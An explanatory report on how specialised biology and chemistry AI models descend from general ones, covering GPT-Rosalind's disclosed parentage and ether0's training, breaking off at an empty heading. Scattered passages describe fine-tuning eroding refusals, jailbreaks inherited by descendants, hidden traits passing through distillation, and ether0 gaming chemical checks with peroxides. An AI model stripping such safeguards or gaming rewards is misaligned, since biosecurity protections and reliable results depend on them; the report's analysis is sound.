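# Specialised AI Reasoning Models for the Life Sciences and Their Descent from General Models

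## What a specialised life sciences model is and how it can descend from a general one

A specialised life sciences model is an AI model that its developer sells or publishes for work in biology, chemistry or drug discovery. Many are language models, which respond to a scientist's typed question with an explanation, an analysis or a plan for an experiment. The best-known example is GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI has offered to vetted organisations since April 2026. University groups have built smaller models and put them online for anyone to download.

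General models cover many subjects. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude models and the Qwen3 family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Building a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A developer who wants a model for chemists therefore has a strong reason to start from an existing general model.

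Anyone who buys, tests or regulates a specialised model has to ask where it came from, what its developer must disclose about that origin, and which safety results from the general model still apply. Origin matters for safety because a test of one model is evidence about another only if the two have something relevant in common.

### From a general model to a drug-discovery assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant for medicinal chemists that can review candidate compounds and argue for which to make next. The company starts with a general model, which is a neural network made of simple, connected calculating units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and even a small language model usually has more than a billion of them. Training adjusts the weights, which store what the model has learned. A saved state of the weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone who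 has that file can run the model or continue training it.

The general model's developer has already done the expensive part, pretraining. The network learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal of pharmacology among many other subjects but has not been trained in how to behave.

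Post-training shapes a model's skills and behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and developers reward the good ones, judging them by human preference or, where the task allows, by checking them against a known result. Models also learn to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, since the examples and rewards can include refusals. Reasoning models learn to write out intermediate steps before answering, which is their defining feature, during post-training as well.

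The drug-discovery company can repeat these stages with its own material. In continued pretraining, the model again learns to predict the next token, this time on text from one field, such as journal articles and patents. The company might then fine-tune the model on problems its chemists have solved step by step, and finally reward it when its predictions of a compound's potency match laboratory measurements.

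These stages have different effects, and more training does not always improve a model. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 100 small models, varying the training in controlled ways. One task asked how a change in a DNA sequence leads to disease. On biological pathways like those in its training data, a model built on the smallest Qwen3 they used scored about 0.68 after one pass through the worked examples and about 0.90 after sixteen. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at around 0.73 after two to four passes and had fallen to 0.68 by the thirty-second. Reinforcement learning, applied to a good fine-tuned checkpoint, recovered some of the lost performance. Two variants of one general model can therefore behave quite differently, so a model's lineage has to include the training added at each step as well as the names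 of its ancestors.

The company could also use a stronger model to write the worked answers, then train its own model on them. In this method, called distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model from the teacher's outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation works even when the teacher's weights are secret, and some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

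### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Customers usually buy a system that includes more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Safeguards can apply at either level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, defines model-level safeguards as techniques that change the model's parameters, such as training it to refuse questions about building a bioweapon. System-level safeguards monitor, filter or restrict inputs and outputs without changing those parameters.

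Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5 has a system-level safeguard of this kind for biology. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model produces. When a classifier flags something, the request goes to a less capable model. Anthropic knew at launch that its very broad biology classifier would also catch many harmless questions. In August 2026 it announced a more precise one. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, updated its training data to match and retrained it, without needing to change Fable 5 itself. Biology-related rerouting fell by about 85%.

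Trusted access, meaning release only to organisations that the developer has vetted, is also separate from the model's weights. When someone copies a model and trains it further, the descendant starts with the original's trained refusals, but it lacks the classifiers and vetting unless somebody rebuilds them.

Large developers describe both kinds of safeguard in a system card, a published report on a model's training, tests and protections. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) briefly describes the model's training, reports its scores on medicinal chemistry and genomics tasks, covers tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and explains who may use the model and how OpenAI monitors them. A card may also rely on a carried-over evaluation, a result that the developer measured on the parent model but not again on the specialised variant.

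### Five relations to a general model

A life sciences product can be related to a general model in any of five ways. These differ in how much of the general model's knowledge, refusals and unnoticed flaws passes to the product.

In the simplest case, the developer keeps the general model's weights without further training and changes only what surrounds them, such as its safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page presents Mythos as the company's most capable model class for cybersecurity and biology research, and also states that Mythos 5.2 and the general Claude Fable 5.2 are "the same underlying model". Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anthropic's announcement of the previous pair, *Made with Fable 5.1*, also attributes the whole difference between the two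 models to safeguards.

A general model can also be specialised by giving it tools. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app in which a generalist Claude agent has access to more than 60 skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology. OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for safeguards, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, under which vetted institutions can get "a less restricted version of our services".

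Models with the same weights share everything in them, wanted or not. Anthropic relied on this in June 2026, when it measured a low level of misbehaviour, such as deception, in Mythos 5 and concluded that the level in Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That reasoning is sound for the model but would be poor for the product, since Mythos may fully answer a virology question that Fable's classifier reroutes.

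A general model becomes a parent in the proper sense when further training changes its weights. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5, for example, was "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5". The specialised model keeps most of its parent's knowledge, although heavy training on one field can erode skills in others. It also keeps the parent's refusals unless someone trains against them, which a developer may do on purpose. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's refusals on cyberattacks but trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions.

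Refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safety training modifies surface behaviour and that targeted fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on others. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite models that gave malicious advice on entirely different topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

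A specialised variant can lose some of its parent's protections while keeping the parent's weaknesses, which seem to be more durable. For *One Leak Away* (2025), researchers used several pretrained models to build jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They then tried the jailbreaks on five fine-tuned descendants of each model and found that the descendants had inherited the vulnerability.

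A hybrid descends from both a language model and a biological sequence model, which developers train mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Fesser and colleagues built all their models this way, joining Qwen3 or Google's Gemma to one of three sequence models: Evo 2 for DNA, TranscriptFormer for gene activity in cells, and ESM-3 for proteins. The sequence model turns its input, such as a stretch of DNA, into lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model then processes the sequence and the written question together. During training, Fesser and colleagues adjusted the connecting layer but left the sequence model's weights unchanged.

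In a hybrid, the language model supplies the knowledge of language and any refusals, while the sequence model supplies the knowledge of sequences. It is unclear how well the refusals work on input from the sequence model. A model that has learned to refuse requests written in words has had no obvious training in recognising a hazardous gene that arrives as a list of numbers.

Another way to combine words and sequences is to train one model on both. *SciReasoner* (2025) describes a single network trained on ordinary text, DNA, RNA and protein sequences, and molecules written as strings of characters. Because training starts from a base model, this is further training on unusual data, and the network inherits from the base model in the usual way.

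Distillation makes descent harder to follow, because the teacher and the parent can be different models. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote reasoning about biological mechanisms, a second model filtered it, and researchers used what remained to fine-tune a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. That version had already been distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The resulting small biology model therefore has two teachers, one American and one Chinese, but its weights descend only from Llama.

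A student model learns what its teacher's outputs show. The teacher's skill at the questions asked transfers well, but its refusals transfer only if the examples include some, and a dataset of solved biology problems may include none. One reason Anthropic gives for blocking attempts to distil its models is that others could release the copied abilities without the appropriate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum sees a possible benefit in this selective transfer. A developer might distil a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge needed for weapons, although it remains unclear how well that would stop someone from reconstructing it.

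A student model may also pick up hidden traits from its teacher. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises, researchers told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained on those numbers sometimes came to love cats too, though the data never mentioned them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) later found that related traits often strengthen as well. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of much thinner matrices whose product is added to them. The traits in these examples are also harmless preferences, unlike an error about drug toxicity. Still, the results are a reason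 not to assume that reading the training examples will reveal everything a student could learn from them.

Finally, a developer can train a model from scratch on field data, as with Evo 2 and ESM-3 when scientists use them on their own. Such a model inherits nothing from a general language model, so safety test results from a general model don't apply to it. It also starts without refusals, and adding them is hard, partly because it is difficult to define which sequences are dangerous. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that developers of biological tools were increasingly filtering hazardous material out of training data, whereas methods that shape a model's responses had "only been theorized" for such tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts Evo 2 as general-purpose AI because people can adapt it to many biological tasks, but it is not a language model trained for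 many subjects, which is what "general model" means here.

### Why "purpose-built" does not settle the question

Developers often describe these products by what they are for. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), described the model as "purpose-built" and named no parent model. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* used the same word in June, the month in which the model's system card gave GPT-5.5 as the starting point. These descriptions are consistent, because a purpose-built model can start from a general one, just as an ambulance is commonly built on a van maker's chassis. The term fits both a model trained from scratch on protein data and a general model with a few weeks of extra training. Read generously, it could even apply to a model with unchanged weights and a good set of laboratory tools.

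A buyer also cannot work out the relation from performance, because general models now do work that used to require a dedicated one. Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general GPT-6 models can design proteins, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. A high score in biology is compatible with any of the five relations, so evidence about lineage has to come from what the developer discloses or from the model's weights and answers.

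## What developers have said about the origins of their life sciences models

When a developer keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders can't inspect how it was trained, so the developer's own account is the natural place to start. OpenAI's account is the hardest to follow, because it has released several life sciences models under changing names. It has named the parent model for at least two of them, each time in a short phrase. Anthropic has mostly offered scientists its general models, while Google has offered both general and specialised ones.

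### GPT-4b micro

OpenAI built GPT-4b micro with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on the biology of ageing, and described it in an August 2025 announcement. According to OpenAI, the model started from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. OpenAI then trained it further on a dataset of mostly protein sequences, with some biological text and three-dimensional protein structures converted into tokens. Many of the sequences came with context, such as a written description of the protein or the sequences of proteins it interacts with. A scientist could supply similar context and ask the model for a new sequence to match.

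Retro's scientists tried the model on the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an ordinary adult cell back into a stem cell. The natural proteins do this slowly and in very few cells. The model proposed new versions of two of them, SOX2 and KLF4. More than 30% of the SOX2 candidates outperformed the natural protein in a laboratory screen, even though they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average. The redesigned proteins raised the expression of stem cell markers more than fiftyfold. These markers are molecular signs that a cell is becoming a stem cell, so the increase does not mean that fifty times as many cells completed the change.

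The announcement is fairly specific about the added data but vague about the model that GPT-4b micro started from. A smaller network can't hold all of a larger one's weights, so "scaled-down" could mean that OpenAI distilled GPT-4o into a smaller model, cut parts out of it, or trained a small network from scratch by the same recipe. Only cutting parts out would give GPT-4b micro any of the weights of the GPT-4o that the public used. The laboratory results show that the finished model proposed useful proteins, but they can't identify its ancestor, because a model with a different one might have done so too.

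### The launch of GPT-Rosalind in April 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. At first only enterprise customers in the United States could qualify for access. Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were among the organisations already working with the model.

On the launch page, OpenAI called GPT-Rosalind "our frontier reasoning model" and "purpose-built", but did not say which model, if any, it was derived from. OpenAI did not mention a system card there either, and seems not to have published one for this first model.

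Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) described GPT-Rosalind as a language model "specifically trained on common biology workflows". In Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI's life sciences research lead, Joy Jiao, said the company had designed the model to be better at fundamental reasoning in fields like biochemistry and genomics. A weaker source, Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind Is a New Biology-Focused AI for Drug Discovery*, reported that the training encouraged scepticism, so that the model would reject a poor drug target instead of praising every hypothesis. If these reports are right, GPT-Rosalind was more than an existing model with laboratory tools added, but they do not specify what OpenAI trained it from.

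The launch page contains some hints. OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.4, and GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of the 11 tasks in one research benchmark. The comparison does not establish that GPT-5.4 was the parent. A developer would normally compare a model with its parent to show what the extra training achieved, but would also want to compare a specialised model with a familiar general one, whatever its ancestry. OpenAI also distinguished GPT-Rosalind from its "mainline models", which suggests that it branched from the main line but does not show where.

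The April model was most likely a further-trained version of a general OpenAI model, perhaps GPT-5.4, since OpenAI already owned strong general models and had little reason to pay for another from scratch. This is an inference, and OpenAI did not say at launch that GPT-5.4 was the parent.

### GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its stated parent

On 3 June 2026 OpenAI named the general model behind its next life sciences model, though the product announcement was still indirect about the connection. In it, OpenAI presented "a new model update to our GPT‑Rosalind series" that "combines GPT‑5.5's agentic coding and tool-use capabilities" with stronger performance in drug discovery. That description could fit a model that descends from GPT-5.5, learned from its outputs, or hands some tasks over to it.

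In the system card, OpenAI described the new model as "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5", meaning that it took GPT-5.5 and kept training it. This is the clearest statement of a model's origins in the series, and it appears in a safety document that few customers are likely to read before the product page.

According to the card, the June update to GPT-Rosalind started from GPT-5.5, which suggests that it wasn't built from the April model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it reused the April model's training data or methods. A scientist who tested the April model therefore can't assume that its errors carried over to the June one, even though both were sold as GPT-Rosalind.

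The card contains few details about the added training. OpenAI describes the data as "related to beneficial life sciences capability" and as "additional biology data unrelated to AI self-improvement", and adds that it did not specifically train the model on virology or on creating biological threats. The last point helps indicate where the hazards might lie, but two of the three descriptions concern what the data was not about. OpenAI does not give the number of examples or tokens, or say whether the material came from journals, laboratories or other AI models.

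The name GPT-5.5 also leaves some doubt about the exact checkpoint. In its introduction to the card, OpenAI writes that the new model "receives the same model-level safety training" as GPT-5.5, and later that it "inherits the model-level cyber safeguards of the GPT-5.5 base model". These could be different procedures. To inherit refusals, the model must have started from a checkpoint that already had them, probably one close to the released GPT-5.5, whereas if it went through the safety training separately, it might have started from an earlier checkpoint.

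The phrase "base model" adds to the ambiguity, because in its technical sense a base model has had no post-training and so would have no cyber safeguards to pass on. OpenAI probably meant the model on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is based, and the most likely starting point is a late checkpoint. A test of GPT-5.5's refusals is good evidence about a model that started with those refusals, but weaker evidence about one that learned its own from similar training.

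The card is a more reliable source on whether the model descends from GPT-5.5 than on how similar the two models are. OpenAI has reasons to emphasise both the differences and the similarities. Stressing what is new about a specialised model helps its marketing, while closeness to the parent reduces the work of safety reporting. OpenAI left out results for abilities outside biology on the ground that they were comparable to GPT-5.5's. But OpenAI knows which model it started from, and a false answer would be a serious misstatement in a safety report. The stated parentage also fits the June announcement and OpenAI's own benchmarks, which show gains over GPT-5.5 of roughly one to seven percentage points. Gains of that size are plausible for incremental training, though other histories could produce them too.

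### New names in autumn 2026

OpenAI ended the research preview on 11 September 2026 and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. Published prices took effect on 5 October, and a few days later an unfamiliar name appeared on the price list.

On 10 October, the technology site TestingCatalog reported an entry called "gpt-rosalind-discovery". BioTender (2026), in the Chinese article *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* ("New OpenAI life sciences model revealed, possibly aimed at AI drug-making"), checked the official page and found the entry beside "gpt-rosalind-research". Both cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the page did not explain how they differed. Because "discovery" suggests drug discovery, TestingCatalog wondered whether OpenAI had built a separate model for it.

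BioTender was more careful, pointing out that equal prices could not show that two products had the same training, tools or performance. The new entry might have been an independent model, a tuned version or an old one repackaged.

OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* later described Research and Discovery as two access tiers, which supports the last of these. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and "uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model" with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. By OpenAI's account, then, the entry that looked like a new drug-discovery model was an existing model offered on different terms. Research and Discovery therefore resemble Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

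The help page does not specify whether all the Discovery safeguards are outside the model. If OpenAI added some by further training, the two tiers would run on slightly different weights. The word "existing" suggests that they do not, but a buyer who planned to apply test results from one tier to the other would need to ask OpenAI.

On 30 October, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for another model in the series. On the help page, OpenAI lists a "GPT-6 Rosalind Research" for a limited set of approved organisations and tells developers to request it as "gpt-6-rosalind", but does not state which model it was derived from.

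The number in the Rosalind model's name suggests only that its parent is some member of the GPT-6 family, much as the "5.5" in the June model's name matched its parent. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a page that collects the company's safety reports, lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Cyber, along with GPT-6.1 Terra, and these may not share all their training. The word "addendum" in the Rosalind report's title doesn't identify the parent either. Two neighbouring titles on the page show that they supplement the reports for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, but the Rosalind title mentions no other model. A statement about training would be better evidence. The addendum has a section called "Model Data and Training", the same heading under which OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 as the parent in June.

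By November, then, OpenAI was using at least these names:

| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | The series as a whole, and also whichever model a customer's approval covers |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | The June 2026 model, trained from GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | The 5.5 model in the Research tier |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | The 5.5 model with different safeguards and closer monitoring |
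| GPT-Rosalind-6 | The model in the October 2026 addendum |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Apparently the same model, as offered to Research customers |

This is a nuisance for science as well as for regulation. A laboratory that reports using "GPT-Rosalind" in 2026 has not told its readers which model produced the result. It could have been the April model with no stated parent, the June descendant of GPT-5.5 or the October release. The date helps but doesn't always identify the model, because OpenAI lets customers keep using the GPT-5.5-based model for existing work after they gain access to the newer one.

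OpenAI's *Rosalind* presents Rosalind as the company's life sciences brand, which also covers software and brings the model to researchers through a workspace called Rosalind Workbench. OpenAI states on its help page that people can use the Workbench without access to GPT-Rosalind, so a scientist can work "in Rosalind" with a general model. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from 15 October, calls GPT-Rosalind the company's "dedicated life sciences model" and describes it as combining reasoning with the Workbench. This wording makes it easy to credit the model with the software's abilities, or the software with the model's, although the two can have quite different origins.

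OpenAI doesn't always name the model it improved on. On its brand page, it advertises a 53.7% increase in GPT-Rosalind's "performance per token" on a genomics benchmark without giving a baseline. The baseline seems to be GPT-5.5, since the June announcement's results for the two models give almost the same figure when the accuracy ratio is divided by the ratio of tokens used. Most of the increase comes from shorter output, as accuracy rose by little more than a percentage point.

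### What Anthropic and Google offer instead

Anthropic's main life sciences products are general Claude models with scientific tools. Claude for Life Sciences, announced in October 2025, connected Claude to laboratory software and research databases, and the newer Claude Science app also uses a generalist agent. When GPT-Rosalind appeared, Gadget Review contrasted it with Claude, which could access bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, but remained a general model.

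Mythos is the case most likely to confuse a buyer, because Anthropic promotes it for biology research under a separate name, although it shares its underlying model with the general Claude Fable. Anthropic's statement that the two are the same model is more informative about lineage than "incrementally trained from". If two products run on the same weights, there is no extra training and no added data to describe. The statement doesn't indicate how much biology went into the shared model.

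Three life sciences systems that Google announced in 2025 differ in how they relate to general models. AI co-scientist, introduced in February, is a group of cooperating software agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. Google built it with Gemini 2.0, a general model. TxGemma, released in March, is a set of models for drug development that Google fine-tuned from its open general model Gemma 2. AlphaGenome, introduced in June, is a biological sequence model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. Google did not derive it from a language model.

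Google named the starting model for both of the products that had one. It also published TxGemma's weights, so outsiders can compare the model with its parent directly instead of relying on Google's word. They can't make this comparison for GPT-Rosalind. Nor can they easily query it through someone else's product, because OpenAI restricts its use to approved internal work and excludes customer-facing services.

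Ars Technica observed in April that GPT-Rosalind appeared to differ from most large technology companies' science models, which had taken a more generic approach. That was a fair description of commercial language models, although TxGemma was already an exception. By November the contrast was less clear even within OpenAI, whose protein-design work with its general GPT-6 models covered binders, new sequences for given structures and the redesign of antibodies. If a general model can already do this, a specialised model built from it may get much of its biological skill from the general one. Customers might then be paying as much for changes in refusals, access and efficiency as for new knowledge.

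### What a parent's name leaves out

Because OpenAI has named the parent model, a buyer knows which earlier safety report to read and which model's weaknesses to look for first. The name also shows that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was not built from scratch for biology, although a casual reader could easily take "purpose-built" to mean that. But OpenAI's statement would be equally true of some very different models.

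OpenAI does not say how much computing power it means by "incrementally" training a model from GPT-5.5. The description could cover two days of fine-tuning on a few thousand worked problems in medicinal chemistry, or two months of continued pretraining on a vast collection of biological papers, followed by reinforcement learning against laboratory results. The word suggests something nearer the first, but an increment to a model as large as GPT-5.5 could still be an enormous training run by academic standards.

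The card also doesn't describe the training method, apart from reporting that the model learned not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. Fesser and colleagues showed how much the amount and kind of further training can matter, so without those details a reader can't predict how GPT-Rosalind-5.5 will do on unfamiliar problems. The statement also doesn't rule out distillation. The model's weights could descend only from GPT-5.5 while a different model wrote many of the training examples and so passed on some of its mistakes.

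Leaving the checkpoint unspecified will matter more as developers revise general models without renaming them. OpenAI lists an October 2026 update for both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for Luna dated 29 October. If OpenAI had trained a biology model from "GPT-6 Luna" that autumn, the name would not have shown which version of Luna it started from. A safety result for Luna might then have come from a different version than the one used for the biology model.

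## How openly documented biology and chemistry models were built

OpenAI has named the parent model of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 but has published little about its later training. Some other developers have published nearly everything, including the weights they started from, the data they added, how they rewarded the model and how many chips they used. Their models are probably much smaller than GPT-Rosalind, but their papers show in detail how a general model becomes a chemistry or biology model.

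In June 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters (weights). *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes its training stage by stage and is one of the fullest accounts of how such a model was built.

### The starting point of ether0

FutureHouse's ether0 takes a question in English, reasons in English and answers with a molecule written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is written CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom, with the hydrogens left out. Because SMILES is text, FutureHouse could train an ordinary language model on molecules without attaching the second network that hybrid models use.

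FutureHouse built ether0 from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501, a general model from the French company Mistral. The name identifies a specific checkpoint. "Instruct" means that Mistral had already post-trained the model to follow instructions, and "2501" is its date, January 2025. ether0's training therefore began with whatever chat skills and refusals that version had. OpenAI left the equivalent starting point unclear for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

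Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) built ether0 from a general model, as they explain in *ether0*, its announcement. General models of the time could discuss chemistry well but were bad at working with actual molecules, and struggled even to count the oxygen atoms in one. The team guessed that the knowledge was already in the weights and that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning would make it usable.

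The added training used 640,730 questions of 18 kinds. Some asked for a molecule with a given formula, or for a change that would make a molecule more soluble in water. Others asked for the product of a reaction, a way to make a compound from ingredients that can be bought, or which of several molecules has a certain smell. FutureHouse chose questions whose answers a computer can check. Ordinary code can check a formula by counting the atoms in the proposed molecule. For solubility, the check relies on another trained model's prediction, so an answer marked correct could still be wrong.

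Although ether0's training record is very open, the number of questions is uncertain. The paper's own breakdown by task adds up to 631,879, but the version that Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) presented at the NeurIPS conference gives 577,790. The difference does not affect ether0's lineage.

### Worked examples from another model

FutureHouse first had to teach Mistral's model to reason at length before answering. It gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, a sample of the questions and collected its responses. On many tasks, R1 was right less than 1% of the time. FutureHouse kept the wrong answers because this stage was meant to teach the model to reason and use the required format, and accuracy could come later. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro filtered out a few incoherent examples, and Mistral's model shortened the rest. That left 14,021 worked examples for supervised fine-tuning.

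DeepSeek-R1 is therefore one of ether0's teachers, although ether0 contains none of its weights. FutureHouse mainly wanted to copy R1's way of working. When it had Mistral's model shorten the examples, it asked the model to preserve places where R1 checked a result, gave up on an approach or worked backwards from a goal.

### Learning from a group of answers

FutureHouse next trained several specialist models, each on one task or a few related ones. It used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model learns by comparing its own answers to the same question. The paper reports seven specialist models, but its list of training settings has eight.

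An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. One specialist could also earn 0.5 for a molecule that had the right formula but missed another requirement. For each question, the model produced several answers, and each answer received a score called the advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

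Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose the model gives four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which would give +0.87 and −0.87.) The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable.

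Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The one correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58.

If all four answers to a question are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. At times, up to 90% of the questions in a batch for ether0 were of this kind, so FutureHouse kept a list of questions that the current model got right only some of the time and drew part of each batch from it. In the run on predicting reactions, this kept the share of questions the model could learn from above 40%, whereas in a run without the list it fell to nearly 20%.

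According to the announcement, FutureHouse had no worked examples for one of the tasks, and the model's accuracy on it stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps. Then the model happened to get a few answers right and began to improve. The formula also helps explain this delay, because until that first success, no group of answers contained anything for the model to learn from.

GRPO limits how much the model can change in a single update. FutureHouse also added a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model saved earlier in training. The strength of this penalty partly determines how similar a descendant remains to its ancestor.

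A model trained on rewards learns to produce whatever passes the check, which may not be what a chemist wants. When FutureHouse tried simpler checks, the model inserted peroxides to reach the required number of oxygen atoms and hydrazines to raise solubility. FutureHouse considers both groups undesirable in a drug-like compound. It switched to a stricter rule that counted a molecule as plausible only if its rings and small fragments also occurred in compounds that chemists had already made.

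### Merging the specialists

FutureHouse collected 186,010 correct answers from the specialists' training, along with the reasoning that led to them, and added the 14,021 earlier examples. According to the *ether0* model card, FutureHouse then fine-tuned the original Mistral model again on the combined set, so ether0 does not include the specialists' weights. A family tree that traced only weights would therefore omit the specialists, even though ether0 learned much of its chemistry from them.

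OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning, and FutureHouse discarded answers with bad ratings before passing on the rest. In one early version, this filter removed reasoning that contained Arabic characters, and the model started to use Cyrillic characters in its next round of training. FutureHouse then added a rule that also excluded a long list of other scripts.

The merged model went through GRPO on all the tasks together, with four answers to each question. This phase took four days on 384 Nvidia H100 chips and ran for 434 steps of 768 questions each, or about 1.3 million answers in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had reworded three-quarters of the questions so that the model would not depend on familiar phrasing.

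Finally, FutureHouse trained the model to refuse requests involving chemicals on the two strictest lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as questions about making explosives or poisons. FutureHouse can monitor and filter requests to the scientific agents on its own platform, but not requests to a model that people download, so it had to build some of the protection into the weights.

The paper's scores were measured before this last stage, so they apply to an earlier version of the model than the downloadable one, though both are called ether0. According to the model card, FutureHouse tested the released weights separately and published those results on the card.

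The paper's abstract accurately describes ether0 as "based on Mistral-Small-24B", but it omits four models from three other companies that wrote, reworded or selected parts of the training material. OpenAI's one-phrase account of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could omit just as much.

### What the training gained and lost

Among the models FutureHouse tested, ether0 had the highest accuracy on every open-ended task. Its competitors included OpenAI's o1, versions of Claude, and four human experts who could use a drawing program but could not search for answers. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. When the prompt also contained a labelled example, ether0 did better than all the general models tested. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and general models have improved greatly since, so the results are better evidence of what FutureHouse's training could add than of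 which model a chemist should use now.

FutureHouse also compared ether0 with the Molecular Transformer, an older network that only predicts reactions. After about 46,000 training examples, ether0 was right 70% of the time. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. When FutureHouse retrained it from scratch on ether0's smaller set, its accuracy never rose above 30%.

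Narayanan and colleagues present this as evidence that a reasoning model needs less data, but part of ether0's efficiency comes from the earlier training of its base model. Its 46,000 examples added to what Mistral's model had already learned from general text, presumably including a lot of chemistry, while the retrained Molecular Transformer had only the reactions to learn from.

To test the value of reasoning more directly, FutureHouse fine-tuned another model on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The two models differed in little else, and the one trained without reasoning did worse on most tasks.

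During training, ether0 also lost some of its parent model's skills. It can no longer hold a conversation, and its textbook knowledge is poor. When a question uses common names, it often confuses lysine with glutamic acid, although it should reason correctly about both when given their structures. Its reasoning also became stranger, because the training rewarded only the final answer. In one run, the made-up word "reductamol" appeared at around step 50 and was common from then on.

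FutureHouse's *ether0* code repository contains the reward functions and links to the weights and test questions, but not the training code, so another laboratory could follow the recipe closely but not repeat it exactly. FutureHouse's account also starts from Mistral's finished model and does not describe what Mistral trained it on.

### Training on rewards alone

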